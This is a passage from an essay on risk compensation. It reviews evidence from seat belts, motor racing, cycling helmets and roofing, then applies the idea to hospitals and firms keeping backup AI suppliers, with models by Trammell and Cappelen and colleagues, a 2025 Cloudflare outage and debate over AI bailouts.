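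Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths in cars by 5% to 9%. Weaker laws, which let the police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another reason, had smaller and less certain effects. In the main calculations, neither kind of law had a detectable effect on deaths among people outside cars.

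A few of the alternative calculations pointed to an offset. In three of the four versions that gave more weight to states with more people, a change from the weaker to the stronger kind of law was associated with more deaths among people outside cars. Most of the calculations showed no offset, but these exceptions are a reason not to put it at exactly zero.

The benefit did not fade either. In one version of the analysis, the stronger laws cut deaths in cars by about 4.5% in their first year, an estimate too uncertain to rely on by itself, and by about 8% after four years or more. Wilde's theory predicts that the benefit would shrink over time. His defenders could reply that a belt law punishes unsafe behaviour and so lowers the level of risk people accept, but critics of the theory object to this kind of reply.

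Some people do drive differently when belted. ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless* describes a Dutch experiment on real roads with people who habitually refused to wear seat belts. When they buckled up at the experimenter's request, they drove faster, followed the car in front more closely, changed lanes at higher speeds and braked later. Belt laws are meant for drivers like these. Perhaps their response was too small, or too few drivers shared it, to affect the number of deaths across a state.

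### Racing drivers

Road accidents depend on the weather, the state of the roads and the mix of people driving. NASCAR stock-car races vary much less in these ways, since professionals drive similar cars, mostly on dry tracks. In *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007), Sobel and Nesbit studied races from 1972 to 1993. Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that this let them follow the same drivers on the same tracks as the cars became safer.

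The drivers had more accidents in safer cars but fewer injuries overall, according to a summary in Jayski's *Study* (2007). Their behaviour offset only part of the safety gain, so Insurance Journal was wrong to say in its headline that safety had backfired. Andrew Maness later analysed 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and found that a 10% improvement in driver safety made driving up to 3.8% more reckless, according to the economics blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, a 3.8% increase would mean that injuries fall by about 6.6% instead of 10%, an offset of about a third.

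A safety measure that benefits drivers can still harm other people. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found that a major NASCAR safety rule led to more accidents on the track and more danger for spectators and pit crews, whom the rule didn't protect. Peltzman thought he had seen the same shift in risk from drivers to pedestrians.

Formula One drivers may have completely offset the safety measures in their sport. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers the seasons from 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties about the same. Estimates of the offset in racing therefore range from about a third to 100%. But racing drivers earn their living by going as fast as they dare, and ordinary drivers have much less to gain from braking late.

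### Cyclists and roofers

Campaigners have often used risk compensation as an argument against bicycle helmets. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets. Eighteen did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. Ten suggested that helmeted cyclists behave more safely than others.

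That count makes the case against an offset look stronger than it is. Careful people may be more likely to buy helmets, so helmeted cyclists could ride more safely than others even if wearing a helmet made each of them take slightly more risk. Only three of the studies observed the same cyclists with and without a helmet. None of the three supported risk compensation by the reviewers' standard, but in one of them, cyclists who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while those who were not used to helmets rode at the same speed either way. The reviewers did not count this as support, because slowing down without a familiar helmet does not show that people take more risks when they start wearing one. It suggests that people who are used to protection notice when it is missing.

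The two supportive studies came from one laboratory in Britain. In one of them, the psychologist Ian Walker measured how closely cars passed him on his bicycle, and concluded that drivers left less room when he wore a helmet. Olivier and Walter analysed his data again in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing* and found no effect of the helmet on how often cars passed within a metre. (Olivier is also one of the authors of the 2019 review.)

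In the other, *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), Gamble and Walker told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, mounted on either a helmet or a baseball cap. Those in helmets took more risks in a computer game about inflating a balloon. The helmet couldn't protect them in the game, so they weren't trading safety for speed in the way Peltzman had in mind. If the result holds up, wearing safety equipment makes people bolder whether or not it protects them. A more recent review, *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, concludes that any change in cyclists' behaviour probably matters less than the serious injuries and deaths that helmets prevent.

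Researchers at Virginia Tech saw a much clearer response on a simulated roof. Mohammadhasanzadeh (2020), in *Worker's Behavioral Adaptation to Safety Interventions and Technologies*, had people lay shingles on a physical roof section with a 27-degree slope, inside a virtual scene with height, wind and noise. Each person worked without protection, with a harness that would stop a fall, and with both the harness and a guardrail. With protection, they felt less stress, stepped closer to the edge, leaned over it, spent longer in danger and had more near misses. The response was strongest with both protections. By one measure, risk-taking rose by up to 55%.

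The participants in that measurement were students who knew they could not really fall, and the experiment recorded behaviour and near misses, not injuries. If injuries rose in proportion to risk-taking, a roofer who took 55% more risk would still be safer with a harness and guardrail that prevented more than about 36% of injuries. Mohammadhasanzadeh cautions that the results do not make safety equipment useless.

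People can also respond to one safety measure by becoming more careful elsewhere. Garza, Geller and Hasanzadeh (2023) describe delivery drivers at two stores who agreed to stop completely at junctions at least 80% of the time. The drivers helped set this goal at one store, and managers set it at the other. Both groups met it, but the drivers who helped set it also began to use their turn signals and seat belts more.

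### When people adjust

These results differ so much that an average would be of little use without some idea of when people compensate. James Hedlund reviewed the evidence in a lecture published in 2000 as *Risky Business* and described four conditions. People are likely to compensate only if they notice the measure, it affects them, they have a reason to change their behavior, and they are free to do so.

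Racing drivers meet all four conditions. They know what equipment they have, it protects them personally, speed wins races, and nobody else controls the car. Ordinary drivers notice their seat belts, but traffic and speed limits restrict what they can do with the extra safety. An energy-absorbing steering column should cause hardly any offset, because most drivers never think about it. Better brakes should cause more, because drivers feel the difference at every stop. Vrolix quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks predicted that drivers would soon learn their new, shorter stopping distance and leave no greater margin than before.

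Hedlund's conditions fit most of the evidence, although fitting conditions to known results is easier than predicting new ones. The condition that people notice the safety measure is harder to apply to levees. A family that has just moved in behind a levee may never have noticed it and may simply believe that the area does not flood. People can respond to the absence of trouble without knowing what prevents it, so the condition makes more sense if it includes noticing a measure's effects as well as the measure itself.

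In the hospital with two AI suppliers, the managers who signed the second contract know about it. The ward staff may not know that a second supplier exists, but they will notice that the monthly outages have stopped. On Hedlund's account, the managers are the more likely group to offset the added safety, because they gain if the AI does more work and are free to assign it. A rule limiting what the hospital could delegate would remove that freedom, much as a ban on building does behind a levee.

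### A familiar argument against reform

Some readers distrust any claim that a safety measure will backfire, because opponents of reform have made similar claims for centuries. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman called the argument that a reform will produce the opposite of what its supporters want the perversity thesis. He also described the futility thesis, that a reform will change nothing, and traced both through attacks on the French Revolution, the expansion of voting rights and the welfare state. The claim that protection backfires is an example of the perversity thesis, while risk homeostasis is closer to the futility thesis.

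The dispute over helmets shows why the suspicion is reasonable. Esmaeilikia and colleagues cite groups that have used risk compensation to oppose helmet laws, call for their repeal, or argue that governments should not even encourage helmets. The studies do not support such strong conclusions. But a plausible story about careless people is enough for someone who wants to block a safety measure, and such stories are easy to invent.

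But a type of argument with a bad record can still be right in a particular case. Formula One drivers may have cancelled the whole benefit of safer cars, and a levee can push flood water higher however people nearby behave. The objection does show that a plausible mechanism is not enough to conclude that protection does harm. This applies to the levee argument about AI too, and anyone who makes that argument should be able to say how large an offset they expect and how they would measure it.

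Even if people offset much of a safety measure's benefit, that would not be a reason to remove it. Limits on building behind a levee, for example, would reduce the development that the levee encourages while keeping its flood protection.

### How large the offset usually is

The better studies suggest that ordinary road users offset much less than 100% of a safety measure's benefit, and often too little to detect. The seat-belt results are consistent with a moderate offset, but not with the complete offset that Wilde predicted, unless the level of risk he thought people aim for changes whenever a measure works. Offsets of a third or more appear among racing drivers, who have unusually strong reasons to trade safety for speed. Evidence that protection increases total harm is rare, and the seat-belt studies that seemed to find it mostly had weaker designs.

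Most of this research measures how carefully people do something, not how much of it they do. Cohen and Einav divided deaths by miles driven, as did Anderson and colleagues. If safer cars encouraged people to drive farther, the additional deaths would not raise the rate per mile. Between 1983 and 1997, American road deaths per mile fell while the total hardly changed, because Americans drove more. Population growth and higher incomes may account for all of the extra driving, but studies of deaths per mile cannot show whether safer cars contributed. Miles driven correspond to houses behind a levee and to work delegated to AI. The amount of delegated work matters most for the hospital, and the road studies provide the least evidence about it.

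An offset percentage measured on the roads also implies a much bigger change in behaviour when the protection is strong. A racing driver can offset a third of a small improvement by braking slightly later, but the hospital would have to delegate between two and five times as much work to offset a third of the second supplier's benefit. That supplier should reduce the hospital's expected loss from 480 hours of work a year to 40, and offsetting a third of the 440 hours saved would bring the loss back up to about 187 hours a year. To reach that figure, the hospital would have to delegate about 373 hours of work a day, instead of 80, if the clerks kept their skills, or 187 hours a day if they lost all their skill.

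## The case that backups would deepen dependence on AI

The hospital would offset much of the second supplier's benefit only if it changed its behaviour far more than drivers do in safer cars. A backup could plausibly cause a change that large, because it affects both which tasks are worth handing to AI and whether it is worth paying people to keep the skills to do those tasks themselves. Managers could become much more dependent on AI without being reckless, just by following their budgets.

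### Four steps from a backup to a worse outage

The argument starts from the undisputed point that backups reduce failures. When one AI service stops, software passes the work to another, so a task that used to fail ten times a year might fail once. Similarly, a levee reduces flooding in a field that used to flood every few years. The comparison is close so far, except that a levee also raises the water in the floods that top it. AI backups have no exact equivalent of this effect, though users who all switch to the same reserve service at once could overload it.

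If backups make AI failures rarer, more tasks become worth delegating. Suppose AI would save a firm $30,000 a year on some kind of paperwork, and the firm loses $5,000 on any day when the paperwork doesn't get done. With ten outage days a year, the expected loss is $50,000, so the firm leaves the work with its staff. With one outage day, the expected loss is $5,000, so the firm hands the work to AI. A family buying a house behind a levee may reason the same way about flood risk.

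The levee comparison fits less closely here, because a house stands for decades, while a firm can delegate a task to AI in a week and perhaps take it back. Backups would also increase delegation only if outages were what was stopping the firm. If AI would save it 100 a year on the paperwork, the firm would have delegated the work despite ten outages. If the managers held back because the AI made too many mistakes, a second supplier whose AI makes just as many won't change their minds.

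Next, the staff and skills that the firm kept for outages begin to look wasteful. Few managers will defend a training day for a procedure that nobody has used recently. Skills also fade without practice, even if nobody decides to cut them. If a levee had protected the steel plant near Wheeling, its flood preparations could have lapsed in the same way.

But a town keeps sandbags only for floods, whereas a firm employs clerks mainly for their everyday work. Once AI can do that work, the firm may let them go to save on wages, whether or not it has a second AI supplier. The backup causes only the cuts that the firm would not have risked with a single supplier.

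Eventually both services fail on the same day. The outage stops more work than any earlier one did, and fewer people know how to do that work by hand. It is the equivalent of a flood that tops the levee. Hydrologists can estimate a hundred-year flood from decades of river records, but companies have rented AI services for only a few years, and a manager can't tell from such a short record whether to expect a joint failure every year or every twenty years.

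### What the four steps cost a firm

Suppose a firm's daily output is worth 100 and its only AI supplier is down ten days a year. The firm delegates 20% of its work to the AI. Its manual capacity is 80%, meaning its staff can do 80% of the delegated work during an outage. The firm therefore loses 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 on each outage day, or 40 a year.

The firm then adds a second supplier, and both fail together on only one day a year. What that day costs depends on how the firm has changed in the meantime:

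| | Outage days | Work delegated | Manual capacity | Cost of an outage day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10 | 20% | 80% | 4 | 40 |
| Two suppliers, same behaviour | 1 | 20% | 80% | 4 | 4 |
| Two suppliers, more delegation | 1 | 70% | 80% | 14 | 14 |
| Two suppliers, less manual capacity | 1 | 20% | 20% | 16 | 16 |
| Two suppliers, both changes | 1 | 70% | 20% | 56 | 56 |

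If the firm keeps working as before, the second supplier saves it 36 a year. If the firm delegates 70% of its work and its manual capacity falls to 20%, outages cost it 56 a year, more than they did with one supplier. These changes offset about 144% of the saving.

More delegation alone could not have caused the backfire. If the staff can still do 80% of the delegated work by hand, the year costs 14, an offset of about 28%, and it would cost only 20 even if the firm delegated everything. The loss of manual capacity raises the cost from 14 to 56, though it would do less damage without the extra delegation. A firm that delegates 70% of its work can avoid the backfire by keeping its manual capacity above about 43%.

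In the hospital, the growth in delegation mattered more than the loss of manual capacity, because the share of the AI's work that clerks couldn't cover could at most double. In the firm, that share quadruples, from a fifth to four-fifths, while delegation grows three and a half times. Each outage day therefore leaves fourteen times as much work undone, and the total still rises even with a tenth as many outage days. An organisation whose staff can cover most of the AI's work today therefore has the most manual capacity to lose.

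The firm may not have made a mistake, however. Suppose it costs 100 a year in training and practice to keep manual capacity at 80% instead of 20%. With one supplier and 20% of the work delegated, that spending saves 12 on each of ten outage days, or 120 a year, so it is worthwhile. With two suppliers and 70% delegated, it saves 42 on the year's only outage day, so a sensible manager cuts it. The combined cost of outages and preparation falls from 140 a year to 56. The firm also keeps any gains from using more AI on the other 364 days.

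Losing half a day's output once a year won't ruin many firms. An outage is more worrying when it lasts for weeks, or when it harms people who had no part in the decision to rely on AI, such as patients waiting for a referral. It is more worrying still when many organisations have made the same sensible choice. A firm that falls behind can normally send work to a competitor, but that doesn't help if the competitor depends on the same two AI suppliers and has also let its staff go.

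### When both suppliers fail at once

The example assumed one joint failure a year. If each supplier is down ten days a year and they fail independently, both will be down on the same day only about once every 3.7 years. The firm with 70% of its work delegated and 20% manual capacity would then lose about 15 a year on average, well below the original 40. So the backfire in the table depends on the two suppliers failing together almost four times as often as they would by chance, which could happen if their failures share a common cause.

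On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare interrupted both ChatGPT and Claude, which belong to competing companies. Cloudflare stores copies of websites around the world and delivers them to visitors from nearby, and about a fifth of all websites use it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* lists both ChatGPT and Claude among the affected services. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025) confirms the ChatGPT outage and mentions reports of trouble at Claude.

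Cloudflare's chief executive explained the fault the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). After engineers changed the permissions on a database, a routine query began to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to tell human visitors from automated ones. The network's software could handle 200 entries in this file and normally used about 60. When a file with more than 200 reached machines across the network, the software crashed, and visitors to customers' sites saw error pages.

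The disruption began at about 11:20 UTC. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and everything worked normally by 17:06. During those hours, a hospital that reached ChatGPT and Claude through their websites could have lost both its main service and its backup, although neither company's models had failed. Its managers might have carefully compared the two suppliers' prices and accuracy without checking whether both relied on the same company to carry their traffic.

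Some of Cloudflare's own fallbacks had the same weakness. Engineers moved two services to an older version of the software, which reduced the damage, but Prince notes that this version also had the fault. Without crashing, it gave every visitor a score of zero, as if all were automated, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away real people. Software that switches to a backup only when it receives an error message would not have reacted to this kind of failure.

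A human fallback can also fail from the same cause as the AI. Cloudflare also sells a login service that companies put in front of their own applications, and during the first part of the outage that service rejected most people who tried to sign in. Clerks ready to sort referrals by hand could not have done so if they had to sign in through that service to see the referrals.

The outages of 3 September 2026 are harder to interpret. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no trouble with their cloud services that day, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its network was working normally. Anthropic had agreed to rent all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, one of SpaceX's data centres, but it also uses several other companies' infrastructure, so it is unclear whether the fault in Memphis stopped Claude. The Forrester analyst Charlie Dai pointed out that customers who don't know why their suppliers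 failed together can't judge how likely it is to happen again.

Different suppliers can also use the same model. A hospital might buy one company's program for drafting letters and keep another company's in reserve without knowing that both run on Claude. Cursor's trouble that morning shows how a fault at the model's maker can disrupt products that use the model. A shared model could also make the same medical mistake in both programs, so switching between them would not help.

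### A developer who responds to safety

The firm's extra delegation was an assumption. In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell described a model in which a similar response follows from a developer's own preferences. The developer decides how capable an AI system to deploy when the system might destroy humanity. The same mathematics could describe anyone deciding how heavily to use something dangerous.

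The developer chooses a level of capability C, given a level of safety S that other people's research has already determined, to make this quantity as large as possible:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first part is the chance that no catastrophe happens. It is 100% when capability (C) is zero and falls as C rises, but more slowly when S is high. The second part is what survival is worth to the developer. Trammell measures capability by its value to the developer, so one more unit of C adds one unit of value. The constant k is how much more the developer values life without the system than a catastrophe.

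Adding a little capability proportionally increases the value of survival at a rate of 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival at a rate of 1/S. The developer keeps adding capability until the two rates are equal, which happens when C = S − k. If S is less than k, the system is so dangerous that the developer deploys nothing risky.

With k = 1 and safety S = 2, the developer chooses capability C = 1, and the chance of survival is e^(−1/2), or about 61%. Researchers then double safety to S = 4. If the developer left capability unchanged, the chance of survival would rise to about 78%. But the developer now prefers C = 3, and the chance falls to e^(−3/4), or about 47%. The developer still considers this an improvement, because the larger benefit outweighs the greater risk.

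Peltzman argued that seat belts encourage fast driving by making it less dangerous. In Trammell's model, safety research makes capability less dangerous, and when k is above zero the developer adds so much more capability that the overall risk rises. When k is zero, the added capability offsets exactly 100% of the safety gain, so the probability of survival stays at about 37% however much the research achieves. Trammell gives aeroplanes as an example of safety improvements that increased the number of accidents. If aeroplanes were still as likely to crash on each flight as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

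Later improvements made each flight much safer, and the model can reproduce this too if capability has a limit. If capability beyond C = 3 is of no use to the developer, the developer will have reached that limit once S is 4, and any further increase in S will only improve survival. Raising S from 4 to 8 would then raise the chance of survival from about 47% to 69%. The developer doesn't offset the added safety because risk was no longer holding capability back, much as Hedlund thought that people compensate only if they have a reason to change their behavior.

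Trammell expected this pattern, in which added safety raises risk at first and lowers it later, to be typical. He thought risk compensation usually offsets only part of the safety gain, partly because people take time to respond. He wrote that it wasn't obvious to him whether risk compensation mattered much for AI. In 2024 he believed that worries about safety were not holding developers back very much, so easing those worries would do little to make them less cautious. He thought this could change once AI systems could bring enormous benefits along with large dangers.

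In the hospital example, S is the protection that the second supplier provides, and C is the work that the hospital delegates to AI. If the managers have kept referrals away from AI because they fear outages, the model implies that they will delegate more once the backup is in place. If they already delegate everything that AI does well, they will get the backup's full benefit. The percentages don't carry over, because they come from a formula that Trammell chose for its simplicity and because a hospital can recover from an outage. But the model implies that a backup's effect depends on how much work organisations now withhold from AI because it might fail, so someone would have to measure that.

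### The climber and the chalk

Trammell's developer responds to safety by taking more risk. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that safety measures might do harm even without such a response, by postponing the first disaster. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so she will fall from a greater height and break her neck instead of an ankle. A friend who knew this should refuse to give her the chalk.

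The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen. By a failure, the three philosophers mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
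4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and invite readers who reject the conclusion to choose which premise to give up.

They exempt many ordinary precautions, including sterile surgical instruments, aircraft maintenance checklists, door locks and labels on hospital medicines. Sterilising a scalpel doesn't obviously make scalpels more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises don't apply. They accept that checklists may have led to larger aircraft and so to worse crashes, but think the benefits of mass air travel clearly outweigh this. A hospital could defend its second AI supplier on the same grounds.

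One could reject the argument's first premise and hope that safety improves faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will, because every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, and preventing all disasters takes much finer control than causing one. In a discussion of *AI safety* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the measure many campaigners want most is a pause in development. A pause would keep the climber where she is, so the third premise would not hold for it.

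Another reply is to soften the fall. Nets and cushions at the foot of the cliff reduce the injury without helping anyone climb, so with enough of them a higher fall might be no worse. The philosophers accept that ordinary measures like these can be valuable as long as they don't speed up the development of more powerful AI. They doubt that such measures would be enough in a final catastrophe, because widespread harm is harder to undo than to cause, and some harm, such as death, can't be undone. Measures meant to soften a failure may also delay it, and AI would be more powerful by then.

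They are more favourable towards handles fixed to the rock. A climber with handles falls less often, and if she does fall, she can grab them to slow herself. She may climb higher and still expect a less serious injury.

If a hospital's first AI supplier goes down, a second one takes over and the patients notice nothing. The second supplier also makes days without any AI rarer, but it does nothing to reduce the harm on such a day. A practised paper procedure does reduce that harm, although a very good one might also encourage the hospital to depend more on AI.

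The chalk argument applies to the second supplier even if the backup doesn't change how much anyone delegates. Suppose the firm delegates 20% of its work at first and five percentage points more each year. With one supplier, its first outage comes after about five weeks, when it still delegates about 20%. With two unrelated suppliers, its first day without AI comes after 3.7 years on average, when it delegates about 38%. The first failure is therefore nearly twice as large with a backup, as the third premise requires.

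But the comparison should count total losses rather than the first failure alone. By the time of that failure, the firm with one supplier would have had about 37 outage days and lost over 200 in total, even if its manual capacity had stayed at 80%. The firm with two suppliers would have lost about 8.

Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town and then a city. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but we should obviously still save it. They add that the choice is less simple if losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. Likewise, people would have to learn enough from small outages to justify the harm. The levee argument depends on such learning, which the philosophers' four premises do not establish.

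Their argument is therefore most persuasive for a failure so bad that nobody can learn from it. Few outages at a single firm would be that serious. An outage that hit thousands of organisations for weeks might come closer, if they had all lost the ability to do the work manually by then.

### The expectation of a rescue

A second supplier protects customers against a technical fault, but an AI company can also run out of money. If people expect the government to rescue it, that expectation is another kind of backup. Investors would lend to the company at lower interest rates, it could build more data centres, and customers would have less reason to plan for its failure. The expectation alone could have these effects, even if the government never spent anything.

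Federal support for AI financing became a public dispute in November 2025. In an interview on 5 November, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" or guarantee for financing data-centre chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered "Exactly." According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), she said guarantees would "really drop the cost of the financing". Cheaper loans would let the company build more, much as federal money for levees made flood plains cheaper to settle.

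Friar withdrew the remark within hours. ITPro's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* quotes her as saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that government and industry both had a part in building industrial capacity. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote the next day that the company did not have or want government guarantees for its data centres. He added that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions.

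David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there would be no federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five companies making leading models and that others would replace any that failed. Unnamed officials said a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

These denials did not settle what help the industry as a whole might get. In a January letter to Altman, US senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out that nine days before Friar's interview, OpenAI had written to the White House recommending grants, loans and loan guarantees for expanding American manufacturing, including equipment for the power grid. Warren noted that Altman had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI's own data centres but not for AI companies in general. She had also asked Sacks for a commitment in November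 and received no answer.

A government can sincerely promise not to rescue AI companies and still change its mind once hospitals and tax offices depend on them, so even a firm commitment might not convince anyone. Kydland and Prescott made the same argument about flood plains. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse demands for a bailout. By June 2026, OpenAI and the Trump administration were discussing a public stake in the company, which might give the government another reason to agree to a bailout. The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, which reported the talks, noted that a government with shares would have an incentive to protect them.

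Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, rejects the comparison with banks and writes that no technology company is too big to fail. The November dispute doesn't refute him, because it was about guarantees for construction rather than a promise to keep a failing supplier running. It also provides no evidence that customers delegate more because they expect a rescue. If an AI company went bankrupt, a buyer could put its data centres and models back into use.

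A hospital that can switch suppliers gives the government one less reason to rescue either of them, unless both run out of money together. Warren cites a report that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build data centres for it, and some of those partners also rent computing power to other AI companies. If lenders lost confidence in the whole industry, the hospital's main supplier and its reserve could both be in trouble, and the government would find it much harder to keep its promise.

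## Whether people delegate more when AI is made safer

A second supplier or an expected rescue can increase dependence only if people respond by handing over more work, or keeping less skill, than they otherwise would. On the levee view, the hospital's managers will delegate more with two suppliers than they would with one. The sceptic expects them to delegate about the same amount either way. People who think the kind of backup matters expect managers to delegate more if the backup is a second AI supplier, but not if it is a paper procedure that the staff rehearse.

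### What a direct test would measure

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would recruit 100 hospitals that each use a single AI supplier and randomly choose 50 to get a second. Two years later, they would record how many hours of work each hospital delegates to AI per day. They would also switch off the AI for a day without warning, only for work that can safely wait, and measure how much of that work the staff could do themselves.

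Delegation would probably grow in both groups, because AI would improve in the meantime. Only the difference between the groups would be due to the backup. With invented figures, the average hospital in each group might look like this:

| | One supplier | Two suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Work delegated per day at the start | 80 hours | 80 hours |
| Work delegated per day after two years | 160 hours | 200 hours |
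| Manual capacity after two years | 50% | 40% |
| Work lost on an outage day | 80 hours | 120 hours |
| Outage days per year | 12 | 1 |
| Work lost per year | 960 hours | 120 hours |

Delegation rose by 120 hours a day in the hospitals with two suppliers, but the backup caused only 40 of those hours, since the other hospitals added 80 without it. The hospitals with a backup lost 120 hours of work a year, compared with the 80 they would have lost if they had otherwise behaved like the rest. Their changed behaviour offset 40 hours of an expected saving of 880, or about 5%. But they also lost 50% more work on each outage day than they otherwise would have. The table therefore supports both the sceptic, who can point to the small offset, and the levee theorist, who can point to the worse outages.

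Drawing lots is important because hospitals that choose to add a second supplier as a backup probably rely on AI more than others do. A survey would find more delegation among hospitals with backups even if the backups had changed nothing. Seat-belt researchers had the same problem when they compared states and found more deaths where more people wore seat belts.

An AI company could run part of the test cheaply with its own usage records. For a study of how people use its programming agent, Claude Code, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A company with records on that scale could give a random half of its customers automatic switching to a reserve model and compare how much work each half sent over the following year. The records would not show manual capacity, which has to be measured by watching people work without AI.

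Some of the experiments closest to this test gave people more control over an AI's answers, and others varied how accurate the AI was or how much of a task it did, but none varied the backup.

### The option to adjust an answer

People often refuse to use a forecasting program once they have seen it make mistakes, even if its forecasts are better than their own. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would use such a program more if they could correct its forecasts. This is a kind of protection, because they don't have to accept an answer that looks wrong.

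In the first study, 288 people in a university laboratory predicted how 20 real high-school students had scored on a standardised maths test, using nine facts about each student. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model built from the records of thousands of students. The researchers told them the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Participants could earn up to $5 for accuracy.

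When people had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 32% chose to use it. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule half of the predictions, 73% did.

A second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much participants could adjust a model's predictions. Among those who couldn't change the predictions, 47% chose to use the model. The share was 71% among those who could change them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2.

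Being able to adjust a model's estimate by two percentiles is very little protection when the model is typically wrong by 17.5. If people had weighed that protection the way Peltzman thought drivers weigh the risk of speeding, far fewer of them should have used the model when allowed the smallest adjustment than when allowed the largest. They seem to have wanted some control but not to have cared much about the amount. Similarly, people in the helmet experiment took more risks in a computer game while wearing a helmet that could not help them. A backup might therefore encourage delegation even if it would do little good in a real outage.

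In a third study, with 818 people, the researchers assigned everyone a method for the first ten predictions and let them choose one for the next ten. Of those who could adjust the model's predictions in the first round, 30% chose to use the model without adjustment in the second, compared with 12% of those who couldn't adjust its predictions. People who had used a safeguard were apparently more willing to give it up. Dietvorst and colleagues point out that the difference may also have arisen because the people who couldn't adjust the model made no predictions of their own in the first round, and so didn't learn how inaccurate their judgement was.

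Relying more on the model improved people's predictions and raised their pay in this task. In the second round of the third study, people who relied on their own judgement were off by an average of 24.5 percentiles, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model's predictions unchanged and 17.9 for those who could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles. Delegating more was therefore reasonable, just as it may be reasonable for a family to buy a house behind a levee.

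The increases are large for such a small change, but they would not cancel the benefit of a good backup. If the hospital's delegation grew in the same proportion as the largest increase in the first study, from 32 to 76, it would rise from 80 hours a day to 190. With one outage day a year and clerks who could still do half of the work, the hospital would lose 95 hours a year, compared with 40 without the extra delegation and the 480 it lost with one supplier. The extra delegation would offset about an eighth of the backup's benefit, or about a third if the clerks had also lost all their skill. This is only a rough guide, because a share of people choosing a model is not the same as a share of a hospital's work.

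The experiments are at best suggestive about backups, because the model never stopped working, the stakes were a few dollars, and the sessions were too short for anyone to lose a skill. But because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments do show that a safeguard can cause people to rely more on a machine. A further study found the same effect with human predictions, where the option to adjust another person's predictions raised the share of people who used them from 21% to 41%.

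The safeguard in these studies also resembles a human fallback more than an AI one, because a person makes the last correction. This is a problem for the view that human fallbacks limit dependence, since the hospital's managers may feel comfortable giving the AI more to do if they know that a clerk can always step in. A manager who is satisfied with a two-percentile adjustment may not check whether the clerk could really do the work.

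### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A backup could also lead people to check the AI's work less carefully. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to explain why they might. In his model, a recruiter deciding whether to interview an applicant can follow the AI's advice or study the application herself, which takes effort but always leads to the right decision.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 to her and the effort of studying an application subtracts 0.1. If the AI's advice leaves her 80% sure, following it is worth 0.8 and studying the application is worth 0.9, so she studies it. If the advice leaves her 95% sure, following it is worth 0.95, so she follows it without studying the application and is wrong in one such case out of twenty. A more accurate AI leaves her very sure more often, so she checks fewer applications. In this model she makes mistakes only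 when the AI is accurate enough that she skips some checks but is still sometimes wrong. With a useless AI she checks every application, and a flawless one makes no errors for her to miss.

The firm in the previous section made the same sort of calculation when it stopped paying to keep its staff in practice. Both the recruiter and the firm judge the risk correctly, but the precaution is no longer worth the money or effort it takes.

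Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters hired through an online platform. Each reviewed 44 applications for a job that needed mathematical skill. He built the applications from an international survey that had measured people's numeracy, so he knew who was good at maths. Each recruiter got one of three AI tools or none. One tool was almost always right, a second was right about 85% of the time and a third about 75%. The recruiters knew how accurate their tool was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

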